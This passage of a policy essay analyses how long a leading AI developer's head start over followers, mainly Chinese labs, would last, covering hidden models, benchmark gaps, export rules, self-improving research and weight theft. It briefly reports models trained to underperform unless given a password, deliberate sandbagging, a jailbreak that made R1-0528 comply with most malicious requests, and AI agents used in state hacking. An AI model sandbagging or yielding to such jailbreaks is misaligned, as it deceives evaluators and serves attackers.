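DeepSeek matched published models within months, although R1 came unusually close and the best Chinese models were eight or nine months behind in early 2026. The other premises are weaker. If false, some make the window longer than DeepSeek's lag suggests, and others make it shorter.

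### Published models and the leader's best

A dangerous system gives its developer a head start from the day the developer has it, whether or not anyone else can use it. The window is therefore

window = lag between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

The correction can be large. The first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's o3 came nine months after o3's release but 13 months after its announcement. Counting 13 months assumes that the released model was no better than the one announced.

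Some models have no public release to count from. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, only to selected partners. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. A rival trying to match Mythos Preview could not buy it, and outsiders comparing published models would not have seen the gap.

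Followers can hide models too. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If so, a government that judges its lead by the models it can download will overestimate that lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes further difficulties in judging what a model can do. A developer may train its model to perform badly unless the user supplies a password, the model may underperform on purpose, and nobody knows how to prove that a model can't do something. The agenda lists an insufficient American lead first among the ways a government project to win the race could fail.

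### Benchmarks and dangerous capabilities

A follower can be a few months behind on average but much further behind on the capability that matters most. Kimi K3 is the clearest case. It beat the previous best open model on ExploitBench but never gained full control of a target, which the best closed models did in about half the tasks. It did complete a simulated break-in to a company's network once. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper, that unaided intrusion into a weakly defended network is no longer limited to a few closed models.

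Followers have tended to trail most on long, independent tasks, as METR found with R1 and AISI found with later models. If a catastrophe requires such work, the leader's window is longer than the benchmark lag. For misuse, the window is probably shorter, because a slightly weaker model that complies is more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. As Anthropic notes, CAISI found that when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

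Yudkowsky sets the relevant threshold at a system clever enough to build working nanotechnology or make itself more dangerous. No benchmark measures that, and he expects about half the serious problems to appear only after a system has reached the dangerous level. R1's results in school mathematics and programming contests are weak evidence of how long a rival would take to reach that threshold.

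### One model and many copies

The volume of work AI can do already matters in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski thought that the tools were unsophisticated, but that the volume and coordination of the work were new. A developer with ten times the chips can do ten times as much of this work.

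Training a model takes so much computing that a follower who manages it can still run a great many copies on the same machines. DeepSeek says one server with eight chips produces about 14,800 tokens a second for R1's users. That is enough for 740 copies each writing 20 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone types. The 256 servers that trained V3 could run about 190,000 copies at that speed, ignoring the work of processing what the copies read.

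How much this helps the short-window argument depends on the risk being considered. If a few thousand copies of a very capable system could cause a catastrophe, the follower's smaller stock of chips offers no protection. But the stock matters a lot for who will dominate the economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and hardware as three separate gaps. In a summary with the same title, Sytsma writes that DeepSeek's efficiency gains narrowed the capability gap without necessarily narrowing the deployment gap, and certainly not the hardware gap.

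### Whether leaders will go on selling

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, one of the leaders, to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It was releasing new models again by September, but the episode showed that a follower that relies on buying a leader's outputs can lose access to them within days.

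If leaders stopped selling access to their models, their lead would probably lengthen by some months. OpenAI's secrecy about o1's method delayed its followers by a few months at most, although they could still see o1's results and buy its answers. Anthropic expects a much larger effect. It says Chinese developers have stayed close only through their talent, gaps in the chip rules and large-scale distillation, and that closing those gaps and stopping the distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic would profit from both measures, and the small number of exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek does not suggest that DeepSeek's progress depended on them. No one has yet observed how a strong follower would do after a year without the leaders' products.

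### A steady lag and a widening gap

How large a difference in ability a steady lag conceals depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles at regular intervals for leader and follower alike. Then

leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every seven months, a leader with an eight-month lead can do tasks 2^(8/7), or about 2.2, times as long as the follower can. If the length doubles every four months, the factor is 2², or 4.

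| Doubling time | Leader's advantage at a lag of 8 months | Follower's tasks when the leader can do 40-hour tasks | Lag that would keep the advantage at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 18 hours | 8 months |
| 4 months | 4 times | 10 hours | 4.6 months |
| 2 months | 16 times | 2.5 hours | 2.3 months |

Mozilla's estimates, 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 for open ones, fall mostly between the first two rows. If a follower cut its lag from eight months to about five while the doubling time fell from seven months to four, it would be closer to the leader in time but about as far behind in relative ability. This is one way that people who call the gap narrow and those who call it wide can both be right.

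But the window is eight months in every row. The follower reaches any level, including a dangerous one, eight months after the leader. If a set of safety tests takes six months, the leader has two months to spare, whatever the doubling time.

Faster progress makes those tests look more damaging to the leader's position. Suppose the leader stops for six months and the follower does not, so that the lag falls from eight months to two. At a doubling time of seven months, the leader's advantage drops from 2.2 times to 1.2. At four months, it drops from 4 times to 1.4. A leader that sees its lead as a military or commercial advantage therefore has more to lose by pausing when progress is fast, which is also when it most needs the tests. Both Anthropic and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warn that a close race encourages developers to neglect safety. A belief in short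 windows may therefore do harm even if it is wrong, by persuading leaders that they have no time to be careful.

### Whether a short lead could become a lasting one

All the arithmetic so far assumes that the leader's AI does not speed up the leader's own research. Many people expect it will, and that this will break the pattern DeepSeek seemed to confirm. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He hedged this claim more than people who repeat it usually do. He called it a possibility, said it was unclear whether a world where only one side had such systems would last, and made the scenario depend on China not getting millions of chips.

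*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a much stronger version, in which the pace of research depends only on the ability of the best AI systems once AI does the research. On this view, any gap "could only grow over time", and even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

A toy calculation shows what this gets right. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead when its AI takes over most of its research, and its rate of progress then triples. The follower continues at the old pace and reaches the same point eight months later. By then the leader has made what would have been 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability is three times as large as before. But the follower's progress now triples too, so it still reaches each of the leader's levels eight months after the leader did.

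For the lag to grow, the leader's loop has to run faster than the follower's. Fewer chips could cause that, because AI researchers need computing for their experiments just as human ones do. Here is the follower's lag if its progress triples, and if it only doubles:

| Leader's level, by months since its progress tripled | Lag if the follower's progress triples too | Lag if it only doubles |
|---|---|---|
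| At the start | 8 months | 8 months |
| After 12 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| After 24 months | 8 months | 20 months |

Anthropic relies on this mechanism when it says that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". So the claim that a gap can only grow is reasonable if the gap is measured in ability, but if it is measured in time, the claim needs a further reason, such as an advantage in chips. A leader could also use its temporary superiority to hold the follower back, which is what a pivotal act amounts to.

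Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, is the most careful attempt to find out when leads compound. It models two economies whose gaps in technology, deployment and hardware affect one another. The leader can gain lasting dominance through self-improving AI, learning from wide use, or reinvesting the income from AI in more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. In 40% to 60% of them, depending on the setting, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's with the gap still growing. Of these runs, 96% involved self-improvement at the frontier. The median time to reach that point was about ten years, and the shortest was three.

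The percentages describe the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. The times are still useful, because a follower a few months behind would have years to respond before the gap became permanent. In the simulations, a follower could wait until the leader's income was five times its own, then slow the leader's research and restrict its expansion. A follower that did this avoided domination in over 90% of the cases driven by reinvestment but only 12% of those driven by self-improvement.

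The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic wrote in May that developers were increasingly using AI to help train new models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved one of its forecasters' median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The new date is only a forecast, and it changed partly because of a new version of METR's time horizons, so it adds little to what the horizons already showed.

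On the other side, a participant in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* pointed out that developers were already using AI heavily in research and that the sharp jump in capability Yudkowsky expects had not followed. Another replied that there was no reason to expect a jump yet, because the models could not judge their own progress for long, so humans still had to direct the work. The exchange dates from the time of GPT-5.4, and leaders have released much stronger models since.

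If AI had been speeding up the leaders' research more than the followers', Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind. Instead, by autumn most measures showed the lag getting shorter, although in April a fellow at CFR had read DeepSeek's V4 as a sign that the American lead was holding. This is only modest evidence against a strong loop before late 2026, because a loop would show up first in models the leaders had not released.

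### A secret, a theft and a shortage

Three imaginary cases help to separate the things that set the length of the window.

A leader could build a dangerous system and tell nobody. The secrecy would slow followers most if the system depended on a new idea, as reasoning models did. If it came from spending more on methods everyone already uses, followers would build one anyway, because they can see that each increase in spending has produced better systems so far. Meanwhile, the leader would earn nothing from the system and have no outside testers. It also couldn't easily use its lead to persuade others to agree on rules, since they wouldn't know it had one. The secret might not last, either. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could watch for AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and try to detect training runs from the power grid near a data centre.

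If the leader keeps its system in-house but a follower steals the weights, the leader's window ends on the day of the theft, whatever the state of the follower's research. A leader that wants a window of a year therefore has to keep the file safe for a year, however far ahead its research is. A model of V3's size, at one byte per parameter, is a file of about 670 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes about an hour and a half to copy at a gigabit per second. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that developers guarded their algorithmic secrets poorly, and perhaps their weights as well. A thief would not get the leader's training data or the know-how to build the next model, so the stolen copy would age. If task lengths double every four months, the leader's newest system would handle tasks eight times as long after a year, but a system that was dangerous when stolen would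 still be dangerous.

In the last case nobody keeps a secret or steals anything, but the follower has only a tenth of the leader's chips. If it learns every new method at once, its delay is the time it needs to make up a factor of ten:

delay = ln 10 ÷ ln(yearly growth in the follower's effective computing)

Epoch AI's rates of progress give the following delays:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Delay |
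|---|---|---|
| The follower gets no more chips and benefits only from better methods | 3 times | 25 months |
| The follower's computing grows as fast as the leader's, but stays at a tenth | 13.8 times | 10 to 11 months |
| The same, but the follower puts half its chips into its main training run and the leader a fifth | 13.8 times | 6 months |

In the last row, the follower's training run is a quarter the size of the leader's, so it has only a factor of four to make up. To free up the compute for a run that size, it does fewer experiments and serves fewer users. Amodei told ChinaTalk that whether DeepSeek goes on making models near the frontier depends on how many chips it can get.

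The 25 months in the first row are close to Yudkowsky's two years. This is a coincidence, since he did not calculate his figure, but he describes the same mechanism, in which better methods let an actor with a small fraction of the leader's computing do what only the leader could do before. By the same formula, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's chips would need a little over four years, and one with a thousandth a little over six. Chip controls can delay a particular follower, but as long as methods improve and spread, less well-equipped followers will keep arriving after it. However, a follower that is content with good commercial models may never try to build the system that the leader fears, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.
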